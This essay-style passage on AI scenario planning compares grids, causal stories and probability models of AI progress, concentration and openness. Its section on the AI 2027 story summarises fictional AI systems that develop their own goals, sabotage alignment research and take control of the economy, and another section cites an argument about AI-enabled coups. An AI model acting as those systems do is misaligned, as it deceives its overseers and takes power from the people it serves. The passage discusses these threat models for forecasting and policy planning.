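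Readers' limited attention is a harder problem. There are far more improbable futures than anyone can read about, and each one included in a small set takes the place of a likelier one. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* describes a method that keeps the set small by finding the fewest highly consistent combinations that together include every outcome on each axis. On a two-by-two matrix with strongly coupled axes, it could return just two cells, fast progress with concentrated development and slow progress with dispersed development. Those cover all four outcomes, but a reader would never see fast progress with dispersed development.

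Defenders can reply that an improbable future doesn't need a full scenario. GO-Science describes ten wildcards in a few sentences each and suggests using them as shocks to test a plan, partly because organisations tend to ignore unlikely events with large effects. This saves space but makes the wildcards easy to skip. The leak of a frontier model gets two sentences, while "Unpredictable Advanced AI" gets a full narrative, although in both cases anyone able to run powerful models has access to them. A full narrative makes most sense for a combination that would change the plan and that needs an explanation of how it could come about.

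Giving every cell the same space can also lead readers to treat them as equally likely. If a reader mistakes a 5 percent cell in a two-by-two matrix for a 25 percent one, the plan worth 2.5 seems to be worth 12.5, and the organisation may spend five times what it should. GO-Science gives all five of its scenarios the same layout and level of detail.

Defenders could respond by labelling the improbable cell "unlikely", but busy readers might then ignore it. Printing the break-even probability beside the scenario would probably work better. A minister who reads that a plan is worthwhile if the scenario's chance is above 2 percent has a reason to keep reading, without being led to think that the chance is 25 percent.

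## The case for replacing the grid with a causal story or a probability model

A minister who reads that a plan is worthwhile above a 2 percent chance still has to judge whether the chance is that high, and the answer changes as events unfold. A grid cannot show how one event should change expectations about the next, so some forecasters do without it. If AI uncertainties affect one another, these forecasters would show this directly, either in a story where each event leads to the next or in a model that assigns probabilities to the links.

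### One chain of events

The best-known AI story of this kind is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its AI agents get better at coding and start to speed up AI research. By early 2027 they have almost automated coding, so China steals the company's best model, which narrows the gap between the two countries and intensifies their race. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government draws the AI companies closer, possibly because it sees what AI could do in cyberwarfare. AI systems take over the research and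 reach superintelligence within about a year. They develop goals of their own, and staff notice signs that they are sabotaging alignment research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

A story like this shows the dependence between axes as a series of events. A team working with a grid would ask whether fast progress goes with concentration. In *AI 2027*, fast progress gives a second state a reason to steal from the leader, and the theft brings that state close to the frontier. Capability therefore becomes less concentrated among states, while one company still dominates within the United States. A single correlation could not express both effects. A reader who thinks the theft would fail can also tell which later events to doubt.

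The story branches at the committee's vote. If the committee votes to keep racing, the misaligned systems build successors that share their goals, gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and produces systems that do what their developers intend.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the team added the hopeful ending partly to avoid seeming too confident in the other one. They also tried to write a version in which alignment needs more than a few months, but could not find believable geopolitics that would allow a longer pause. The two endings therefore leave out some important combinations, such as the committee slowing down and alignment still failing, or the committee continuing to race and the systems turning out to be aligned anyway. A reader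 of only the published endings could conclude that the committee's vote alone decides the outcome, although the good ending also needs alignment to be solvable in a short time.

### How probable is a long story?

The main objection to a vivid chain of events is that each added step makes it less probable, while the detail makes it more convincing. If a story has six steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 26 percent chance.

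Coupling makes this problem smaller, because each step only needs to be likely given the earlier ones. Suppose six events each have a 50 percent chance on their own. If they are independent, all six happen about 1.6 percent of the time. If the first has a 50 percent chance and each event raises the chance of the next to 80 percent, the figure is about 16 percent. Multiplying the separate probabilities therefore understates the chance of a tightly linked story, but a long story is still improbable even with tight links.

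Lifland accepts that most of the specific details in *AI 2027* are unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop. But he told AXRP that choosing the most likely event at every step would make a story too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, each month will most likely be ordinary, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event over three years is 67 percent. A believable story therefore needs some individually improbable events, and critics can point to any of them.

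The title added to the confusion. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost everything people can, but their median dates were later. Lifland says many readers focused on 2027 more than the team had expected. He was also disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios in response. Those alternatives matter because a single story describes only one possible future.

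The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for AGI when the story came out and 2030 by the end of 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace all of a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount.

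Events also ran ahead of some parts of the story and behind others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, however, AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the story. Moving every date by the same amount would not fix both errors. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the takeoff by a year, or making it twice as fast, would have taken so much rewriting that the team made few such changes even before publication.

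### Drawing the links

A diagram of causes falls between a single story and a full model. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) recommend one such method, "scenario mapping", for studying the routes to human-level AI in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*. Each scenario is a point in a network, and arrows show which scenarios lead to which. One version typically has 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in most scenario exercises.

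The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project used a similar diagram for the causes of an AI catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues identified 26 factors that affect the risk, either directly or through one another, and broke each one down into factors of its own. A planner can then represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow the arrows to see what else it affects. The diagram takes a lot of work to build, and a missing arrow can mislead its users.

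A small causal diagram can reveal a mistake in a list of excluded combinations. CFG ruled out an all-out US–China race without automated AI research, but its own notes on the causes of AI progress describe how a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could lead to that future. The blockade could cut off advanced chips, which would make larger models harder to build and so make automated research less likely. According to the notes, it would also make an arms race more likely. An arrow from the blockade to each outcome would have shown that the excluded future has a plausible cause.

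### Simulating linked uncertainties

A diagram becomes a joint model once someone adds numbers to it. The usual technique is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for every uncertain input, works out what follows, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the model's estimate of that outcome's probability.

A modeller can link outcomes in such a model by letting one input affect several of them, or by telling the computer to pick high values of two inputs together. If the modeller does neither, the outcomes will be independent in the model, whether or not they are in reality.

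Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, mostly shows how a model's equations can link the pace of progress before human-level AI to the pace near it. Davidson estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI, using the human brain as a guide, and divided AI research into many tasks. As AI automates more of the tasks, research speeds up, which brings the remaining automation sooner. The two paces therefore depend on some of the same inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change these inputs and shows results from 10,000 samples. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Updating it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

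The AI Futures Model covers similar ground but gives a central role to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces better AI, which may have better taste still. Whether this feedback speeds up depends on two quantities:

- β is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research it takes to make AI software ten times more efficient.
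- m is how many tenfold increases in research effort come from the better taste that this gain in efficiency brings.

If the supply of chips is fixed and nothing else improves, each tenfold gain in efficiency takes 10^(β − m) times as long as the one before. If β is 1.1 and m is 1, each gain takes about 26 percent longer than the last, and the feedback fades. If m is 1.2, each takes about 21 percent less time, and progress keeps accelerating until it nears some limit. A small difference in how fast AI acquires taste can therefore lead to a very different future.

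Lifland's December 2025 settings gave a 38 percent chance that taste alone would make progress accelerate in this way. In 17 percent of the simulations, the feedback was at least as strong as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 70 percent as long as the last. Among simulations that reached a "superhuman coder" in 2027, that share was 35 percent. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of a company's programmers much faster and in many more copies.

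The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for this link. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and the modellers specified a correlation between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste. Lifland told AXRP that if coding automation comes soon, it must have needed relatively little computing power and few new ideas, so the remaining steps to superintelligence probably need less too. Early arrival is then a sign of a fast takeoff but not its cause, because both result from how much capability each unit of input produces.

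Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation is right. If full coding automation takes longer, companies will have far more computing power by the time it arrives. The first methods to achieve it may also use that power wastefully, leaving many easy improvements for the AI to find. A late takeoff could therefore be extremely fast. This argument is plausible, as is the one for the correlation, but it would weaken or even reverse the correlation. Two people who use the same model can therefore disagree about whether its most important correlation is positive or negative.

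A joint model is most useful when new evidence arrives, because it can update several linked estimates at once, which a grid cannot do. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, and kept only the simulations in which AI had reached that multiplier by November. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, and AI usually had better research taste, typically matching a median human researcher by September 2026.

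The method has a weakness when the news is very surprising. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. The remaining simulations therefore came from an extreme part of the model, where it may be least reliable. Adding an estimate that AI had been multiplying the pace by 1.2 in May made the forecasts slower again. Simpler extrapolations without the full model gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion that progress had sped up did not depend on the simulations alone.

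### Asking what follows from what

A planner can get some of the same benefits without a simulation by asking forecasters for conditional probabilities, using the same paired questions that a team can use to test whether two axes are dependent. The Forecasting Research Institute builds trees of such questions about AI risk. Experts suggest events that would change their estimates, and forecasters estimate the risk with and without each event.

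*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures approach into a model that separates two kinds of judgement. The first is whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, and the second is whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, it outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027 in the model. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, that takes until February 2029. A planner can therefore watch for evidence about the second skill, which could move the date by 20 months.

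Conditional answers can fill in a two-by-two matrix even when the outcomes on each axis are not equally likely. Take the 35 percent and 17 percent from the AI Futures Model, and suppose that a tenth of all its simulations reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Strong feedback and a 2027 coder then occur together in 3.5 percent of simulations (35 percent of 10). Strong feedback occurs in 17 percent overall, so the other 13.5 percent must come from simulations where the coder arrives in another year. That is 15 percent of those simulations. The tree has two branches for the date, each of which splits again for the strength of the feedback, and its four ends are the cells of the matrix:

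| | Strong feedback | Weaker feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman coder in 2027** | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| **Superhuman coder in another year** | 13.5% | 76.5% |

These cells are equivalent to about 2.2 equally likely ones. The matrix is lopsided because a 2027 coder and strong feedback are each unlikely, not because the axes are coupled. If the axes were independent and their overall odds stayed the same, the figure would still be about 2.2.

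If new evidence raises the chance of a 2027 coder from 10 to 60 percent and the conditional probabilities stay the same, the cells in the top row become 21 and 39 percent, those in the bottom row become 6 and 34 percent, and the effective number rises to about 3.4. The planner has changed one number and kept everything known about the link between the axes. Evidence strong enough to change the first probability this much may also change the conditional ones, so the forecasters should check them again.

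A tree doesn't have to follow causal order. Starting with feedback and then asking about the date would give the same four cells, with a 21 percent chance of a 2027 coder if feedback is strong. Being able to choose the order makes the questions easier to ask, but a planner who wants to know what a policy would change still needs to know which outcome affects the other.

Filling in every branch of a probability tree takes three probabilities for two yes-or-no uncertainties, seven for three, and 511 for the nine that CFG used. A causal diagram can reduce the 511 to 31 or fewer if each of the nine uncertainties depends directly on no more than two earlier ones. But this works only if the influences it leaves out are negligible, and deciding that takes the same kind of judgement as deciding which cells of a grid are implausible.

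### Numbers that few can defend

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its input values have empirical support and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". It chose one of the correlations itself, so the rise from 17 to 35 percent partly reflects what the modellers already believed. The result is useful for showing what follows from those beliefs, but it is not independent evidence that early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

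One important input was the length of coding task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace all of a company's programmers, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that this measure is probably too poorly defined to settle a key part of the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) agreed that the measure had "huge weaknesses" and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

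The equations can be wrong as well as the inputs. Between April and December 2025, the model's central date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. New parameter estimates accounted for only about one of those years. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, including a correction for software improvements becoming harder to find. Testing many input values would not have revealed that error, because every simulation contained it.

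Supporters of this approach can fairly reply that experts may disagree about when AGI will arrive and still agree about what would follow if it came early. If so, a model of the relationships can be more reliable than any one forecast, and readers can supply their own starting assumptions. Lifland and Kokotajlo do something close to this when they put different values into the same equations.

But agreement about how the dimensions are related is also limited. Kokotajlo helped to build a model that links early timelines to fast takeoff, but he questions that link. METR's simpler model doesn't separate research taste from coding, while ronbodkin divides taste in two. Kilian and colleagues studied 14 dimensions, which would give people 91 pairs to agree on. AI experts give very different answers depending on how a survey words its questions, and conditional questions may have the same problem.

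A precise model can also leave out what the planner most needs to know. The AI Futures Model follows the research of a single leading project, so it can't show how many companies or states reach the frontier. Its developers' November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they don't show how governments would respond to danger either. *AI 2027* covers both subjects, but without a probability for each step. A ministry worried about depending on one foreign supplier could use the AI Futures Model to estimate how fast AI might progress, then ask how many suppliers there would be at each speed.

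## Do fast progress and openness decide how many actors reach the frontier?

There are two popular claims about how many AI suppliers there will be: fast progress leaves a single winner, and open-weight models let everyone in. If the first were strictly true, concentration and speed could not be the two axes of a matrix, because some of the cells would be empty. The same would apply to concentration and openness if the second were strictly true. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists speed and polarity (how concentrated power is among AI systems) as separate factors in its textbook account of how AI might take off, but that leaves open how strongly one affects the other.

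### Firms, states, inputs and users

Concentration can refer to at least four things, which don't always change together: how few companies train frontier models, how few states host those companies, how few places produce the chips and electricity they need, and how few people can use the results.

In "Transformation Economy", one of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, two American companies develop the leading systems and hold nearly all of the market. AI is still affordable for most purposes and costs far less than hiring a person to do the same job. The scenario gets the lowest possible score for distribution, yet a small business that only wants to use AI would have little trouble getting it.

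Slow progress can reduce the number of firms at the frontier while increasing the number of states. In the "Plateau" scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, a huge training run disappoints, so funding dries up, start-ups fold, and only the biggest companies are well placed to survive. In the Government Office for Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, a market correction likewise ruins many start-ups but spares the large technology companies, while China closes in on the United States. A planner could cite either scenario as evidence that slow progress disperses AI, if she counts states, or concentrates it, if she counts firms.

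### Turning a lead in time into a lead in capability

AI that speeds up AI research could link fast progress to concentration. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but reaches each point L months later. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival. The same lead in months therefore produces a larger capability ratio when progress is faster.

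Here "capability" can stand for effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for algorithmic improvements. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives the recent doubling time of effective compute as about three months. At that pace, an actor with a six-month lead has four times as much as its follower.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage if the lag stays at six months | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.4 |
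|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1 month |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead is as large as an 18-month lead would be at the recent pace. The capability gap also depends heavily on the length of the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, which at monthly doubling would make OpenBrain 8 to 512 times as capable as they are.

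If the follower's lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, as in the right-hand column, the leader's advantage stays at 1.4 however fast progress becomes. The argument for concentration therefore depends on the often unstated assumption that followers take about as long to catch up when progress is fast as when it is slow.

The lag could even grow. A leader benefits from its own AI researchers before anyone else does. If they double its pace while its rival's stays the same, every calendar month adds a month of ordinary progress to the lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate in November 2026 makes this more than hypothetical, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals were moving any slower.

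A ratio of effective compute also doesn't measure relative power. A model with 64 times the effective compute might be slightly better at writing contracts and overwhelmingly better at finding flaws in software. Whether the leader could use its advantage to shut rivals out depends on which abilities improve over that 64-fold range, and by how much.

### How followers keep up

Followers can shorten their lag by copying the leader. They can read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or steal its files. Knowing that an approach works also saves them from trying the ones that don't. They can also use the leader's products to speed up their own research, in which case the leader's progress directly helps its competitors.

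The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thought that a single project whose AI could improve itself might overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements made in many places, which developers would copy from and sell to one another, so that no single project could advance faster than all the others combined. On diffusion, Hanson's view has held up fairly well so far. Several companies in the United States and China build general-purpose models of broadly similar design, and none has kept an important technique to itself for long. But the debate was mainly about what happens once AI does most of the research, so the years before that are a weak test of his view.

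A leading developer that expects rivals to copy its work can stop sharing it. In the "Take-off" scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the American company FrontierAI decides not to release its latest model and uses it only internally, which saves time on safeguards and leaves the public with little idea of what the model can do. When the company does publish a powerful open model, that model is already five months out of date. This response seems realistic, because the faster AI improves AI research, the more a company gives up by letting rivals use its best model.

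Diminishing returns help followers too. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about a trillion, or roughly 40 doublings, before it reaches physical limits. At one doubling a month, the leader would reach those limits in a little over three years, and a rival on the same path would get there six months later. The leader's advantage would then be gone, unless it had used the intervening months to buy up chips, win government backing or sabotage its rivals. If the limits are lower, the rival would catch up sooner. A fast takeoff may therefore give the leader an enormous but brief lead, which matters much more if the leader acts while it lasts.

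### Explosions in software and in factories

How much speed concentrates power also depends on what makes progress fast. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate:

| Kind of explosion | What AI automates | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms | 50% | Potentially very concentrated |
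| AI-technology | The above, plus research on chips | 75% | More distributed |
| Full-stack | The above, plus the building and running of chip factories | 90% | Broadly distributed |

A software explosion needs no new factories, so whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms can run it alone. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, and that power could end up with one country or even one company if the explosion is large enough. Making better chips would require companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and construction workers, which would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

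One future that Forethought finds fairly plausible starts as a gradual full-stack explosion. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take years to build, but effective compute eventually doubles within months or less. Many countries share in this progress, so a strict rule that fast progress leads to concentration would exclude this future.

However, supplying chips or energy does not give a country a frontier model. A Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines could charge a high price to the only company able to train such a model, and there would still be only one such company. Forethought's argument shows more clearly that power could be spread among suppliers than that several actors would develop frontier models.

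A matrix with a single "fast" row combines futures where software drives fast progress with futures where factories drive it. Suppose one developer dominates in 70 percent of the software futures and 30 percent of the factory futures. If the two kinds are equally likely, one developer dominates in 50 percent of fast futures overall. A team that also estimates 50 percent for slow futures would find no correlation between speed and dominance, though the kind of fast progress matters a lot. It would learn more by labelling the row with the kind of fast progress it has in mind.

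Power can also become more concentrated within a leading country, whether or not it shares the lead. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups argues that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could seize power, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such a group has always needed. Rival companies abroad would do little to prevent this. A world with two AI superpowers, each controlled by a handful of people, would be multipolar even though power within each state was extremely concentrated.

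Slow progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead either. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still produce one, since growth from AI would still be much faster than past economic growth. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double. If AI cut that to two years, a country one year ahead would have a lead equal to almost 12 years of growth at the old rate. Whether that is decisive depends on what the technology can do and whether the leader can keep others from copying it. The argument is a reason not to assume that slow progress keeps power balanced, even if it does in most slow futures.

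### The cost of staying at the frontier

The cost of developing leading models concentrates the work in a few companies, whether progress is fast or slow. The computing power used to train these models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, according to Epoch AI figures cited by the Centre for Future Generations. The Government Office for Science reports that annual capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Few companies can raise that much money, and even fewer can buy the chips.

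A gap in spending has a different effect from a gap in time. A developer with the same algorithms as the leader and a tenth of the computing power has a tenth of the effective compute, however fast AI is improving. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that better hardware and algorithms together improve AI by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. At that rate, the poorer developer is about ten or eleven months behind. If progress slowed to a factor of 3 a year, it would be about two years behind with the same disadvantage in capability. Slower progress doesn't help the poorer developer unless the leader also stops spending.

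A surge of investment can still create a correlation between speed and concentration, even if AI contributes nothing to AI research, because it makes progress faster and competing more expensive. A planner who saw only the correlation might expect antitrust policy to slow AI down, or a slowdown to bring in new competitors, but neither would necessarily follow.

The strongest evidence that capital isn't a permanent barrier came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so reproducing a given model costs roughly a third as much after a year, even before chips get cheaper. This lets followers reach last year's frontier cheaply, but not the current one, because the leaders use the same savings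 to train larger models.

The Government Office for Science expects this pattern to continue, with a few large companies probably still dominating frontier development towards 2030 while many less advanced capabilities become cheap and widely available. If it is right, the number of frontier developers may depend less on the pace of progress than most two-by-two grids suggest.

### What an open-weight release spreads

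In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sharing research and code would probably make the race to advanced AI closer, since followers could build on the leader's discoveries. A closer race would make it harder for one developer to dominate, but it would also leave the leader less time to pause and work on safety.

An open-weight release often shares less than that argument assumes. It may leave out the training data, the training code and the record of failed experiments, and it doesn't include the chips. In the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, FrontierAI trains its open model largely with publicly known algorithms, so that the release reveals little about its recent breakthroughs. Its Chinese rival UnboundAI keeps publishing models but becomes more secretive about its data and infrastructure.

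Training a model can take far more computing than using it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as writing 60 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A hospital or a city government could run a downloaded model for years with a small fraction of the computing needed to train its successor.

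Open weights spread access to AI models much more than they spread the development of them. They do help smaller developers, who can train on an open model's outputs or start from its parameters. This help should become more valuable as models get better at research. Anyone could download a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, but how much research they could do with it would depend on how many chips they had to run it on. Openness would then remove the leader's advantage in algorithms but not its advantage in computing power.

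Measurements suggest that open models lag closed ones by a short time. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025, though the two estimates used different methods. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were still some months behind the best closed ones. These comparisons cover only publicly available models, so they understate the distance to the real frontier, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

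A short lag can still leave a large gap in capability, as the earlier table shows. A three-month lag means a factor of two at the recent pace, and a factor of eight if capability doubles monthly. The ratio hardly matters for other questions, such as whether open models help attackers. In the Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy", open models trail by around 18 months and still give attackers substantial help. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough for that task, even if a better one exists.

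### Depending on someone else's open models

Open models can end a country's dependence on one supplier but make it dependent on another. The most detailed account of this is "Open Frontier", the 2026 scenario to which the Government Office for Science gives its highest score for distribution. A conflict in East Asia disrupts chip supplies, and progress slows after 2028. Proprietary systems remain better for cutting-edge research, but most businesses don't need them and can't get enough computing power to run them. These businesses switch to open-weight models, which need less. Leading AI companies lose value, and by 2030 American, European and Chinese providers compete at affordable prices.

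As a result, medium-sized countries depend less on the United States. But outside the United States and Europe, Chinese systems have become the default, and China sets the technical standards in practice and uses that position to gain influence. Western regulation has little effect on the leading Chinese models. The scenario is therefore dispersed if measured by the number of providers, but quite concentrated in most of the places where people use AI.

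Users can still depend on a supplier after they have downloaded its model. China could not switch off a model running in a Brazilian ministry, but it could stop publishing new versions or publish only the weaker ones. In "Take-off", UnboundAI releases two of its three superintelligent models and keeps the most capable on its own servers. A ministry that has built its software around one family of models, and trained its staff on them, would find it expensive to switch. It might also worry about hidden flaws that nobody outside the developer knows how to find.

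Openness can even reduce the number of states at the frontier. In "Take-off", Europe gives up on having its own AI champion because good Chinese agents are freely available, and concentrates on adopting them safely. This makes economic sense, since there's little point in paying to train something one can download. If enough governments did the same, only two countries would still be developing frontier AI.

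A backlash can have the same effect. In the "Decentralised Mayhem" ending of "Plateau", someone removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of models above a certain size, and small businesses have to buy protection from closed providers. The scenario moves from openness to concentration, so its place on the axis depends on which year is being considered.

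### How two scenario sets treated the links

In 2023, experts linked open access with low capability in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*. Since then, capability has risen while open-weight models have stayed close to the leaders. The length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science. The experts were describing 2030, so they may yet be right. So far, few developers can train the best models, which fits the link they described, but good models are still available to download, which does not.

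The 2026 set nonetheless closely follows the old link between higher capability and narrower distribution. The two scenarios with the lowest capability score 3 and 5 for distribution, the two in the middle score 3 and 1, and the one with the highest capability is again weak on distribution. The 2023 set had one future with top scores for both capability and openness, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but the new set has none. A department that tests its plans only against the new scenarios will never consider very powerful AI held by many competitors. The omission may have been deliberate, since five scenarios can't cover everything, but little has happened in the last three years to make that future seem less likely.

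Özcan and colleagues plot their five scenarios by speed and concentration, and the stories do not run from slow and dispersed to fast and concentrated. The table gives the yearly growth in the largest training run that CFG assumed at the start of four of them, before physical and financial limits slow it down:

| Scenario | Growth per year | Who is at or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | American and Chinese leaders, with a European company close behind |
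| Big AI | 3 times | A handful of American companies |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | The United States and China, joined by the EU in one ending |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | One American and one Chinese company, then others from both countries |

The fifth scenario, "Diplomacy", also starts at 3.25 times, but a major AI incident slows it down, so it is less useful for testing the link. CFG warns that growth in computing power does not translate directly into capability. Still, the most concentrated scenario in the table is "Big AI", where progress is only moderately fast. The concentration there comes mainly from capital, control over chips and access to customers, and much less from AI that improves itself.

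In "Take-off", fast progress concentrates development within each country but leaves two countries at the frontier. Once AI agents triple the pace of research, FrontierAI and UnboundAI both pull away from their domestic competitors, as the lead-time argument would predict, but neither pulls away from the other. UnboundAI gets government subsidies and five times as much computing power through an alliance with a large Chinese company, and it responds to FrontierAI's most important release within two months.

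CFG revised this scenario in the final review rounds, without structured feedback from outside experts. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were doing well against Meta's Llama 4, which suggested that the American lead might narrow and that many organisations could automate AI research at once. CFG therefore introduced an updated ending with a more dispersed and international group of developers, but it does not say which ending this is. By the time the two published endings diverge, second-tier companies from both the US and China have released superintelligent models.

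That revision conflicts with a general claim in the same project. The Centre for Future Generations writes that open-weight developers seem less likely to stay near the frontier in any fast-moving scenario, because feedback will help closed laboratories extend their lead and governments will want control. Yet in its fastest scenario, an open-weight developer, UnboundAI, reaches superintelligence about two months after the leader. The two are compatible if the claim describes a tendency and the scenario is an exception to it. UnboundAI keeps publishing because, after weeks of internal debate, it decides that the danger of American firms consolidating power worldwide outweighs the risks of openness. Planners who want to know whether open models will keep up should probably consider developers' reasons for publishing them as much as the speed of progress.

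### Which cells the evidence thins

In a matrix of speed of progress against number of leading companies, the evidence makes it hard to defend a very fast, software-driven explosion with a dozen equally strong developers. Copying would have to speed up as much as research does, and the leaders would have strong reasons to prevent it. Fast progress with two or three serious competitors remains quite plausible, especially if governments back them or if progress depends on building new factories. Slow progress with one or two dominant companies is plausible too, because training costs and a hold on customers can limit competition without a takeoff. A team should keep all four cells, but the one that combines fast progress with more companies should describe a few serious competitors rather than many equals.

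The link is weaker still when the actors being counted are states. Fast progress could help the United States use its stock of chips to extend its lead, or it could alarm China into trying to reach the frontier through subsidies, theft and open publication. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so there is little reason to remove any cell from a grid of speed against the number of leading states.

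Openness constrains how many developers reach the frontier less than its supporters and critics tend to assume. If anyone can download a model as good as the best private one, and chips are widely available, it is very hard to explain how a single developer could dominate. But one developer can dominate despite open models if those models are several months behind or a few companies hold most of the chips. Closed development is also compatible with several competing powers, since two governments can each build a frontier model and publish neither.

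The most neglected combination is wide access with very few developers. An axis running from "closed and concentrated" to "open and dispersed" has no place for it, although "Transformation Economy" and the years up to 2026 both come close to it. In that future, a government would have plenty of AI to use but almost no influence over how developers build the next model.

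## Does hard alignment bring stronger governance or weaker?

The difficulty of aligning AI may affect how much influence governments gain over developers, but people disagree about in which direction. Some expect hard alignment to cause alarming failures that push governments to act. Others expect it to make safety expensive, so that competing developers skip it and resist rules. On a grid of alignment difficulty against governance response, the first view implies that the more likely cells are hard alignment with strong governance and easy alignment with weak governance, while the second implies the other two.

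### Difficulty and achieved safety

Alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make an advanced system pursue its developers' goals, is a fact about the technology. Achieved safety, meaning how well AI systems actually behave, also depends on what developers and governments do. An axis labelled "safety" is therefore linked to governance by definition.

Suppose that difficulty and governance have no connection, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governance is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose also that AI turns out safe with these probabilities:

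| | Strong governance | Weak governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | 90% | 70% |
| **Hard alignment** | 50% | 10% |

Governance is then strong in 64 percent of the futures where AI turns out safe, but in only 33 percent of those where it doesn't. Safety is therefore correlated with governance even though the difficulty of alignment is not. A planner who confused safe AI with easy alignment would wrongly conclude that hard alignment weakens governance.

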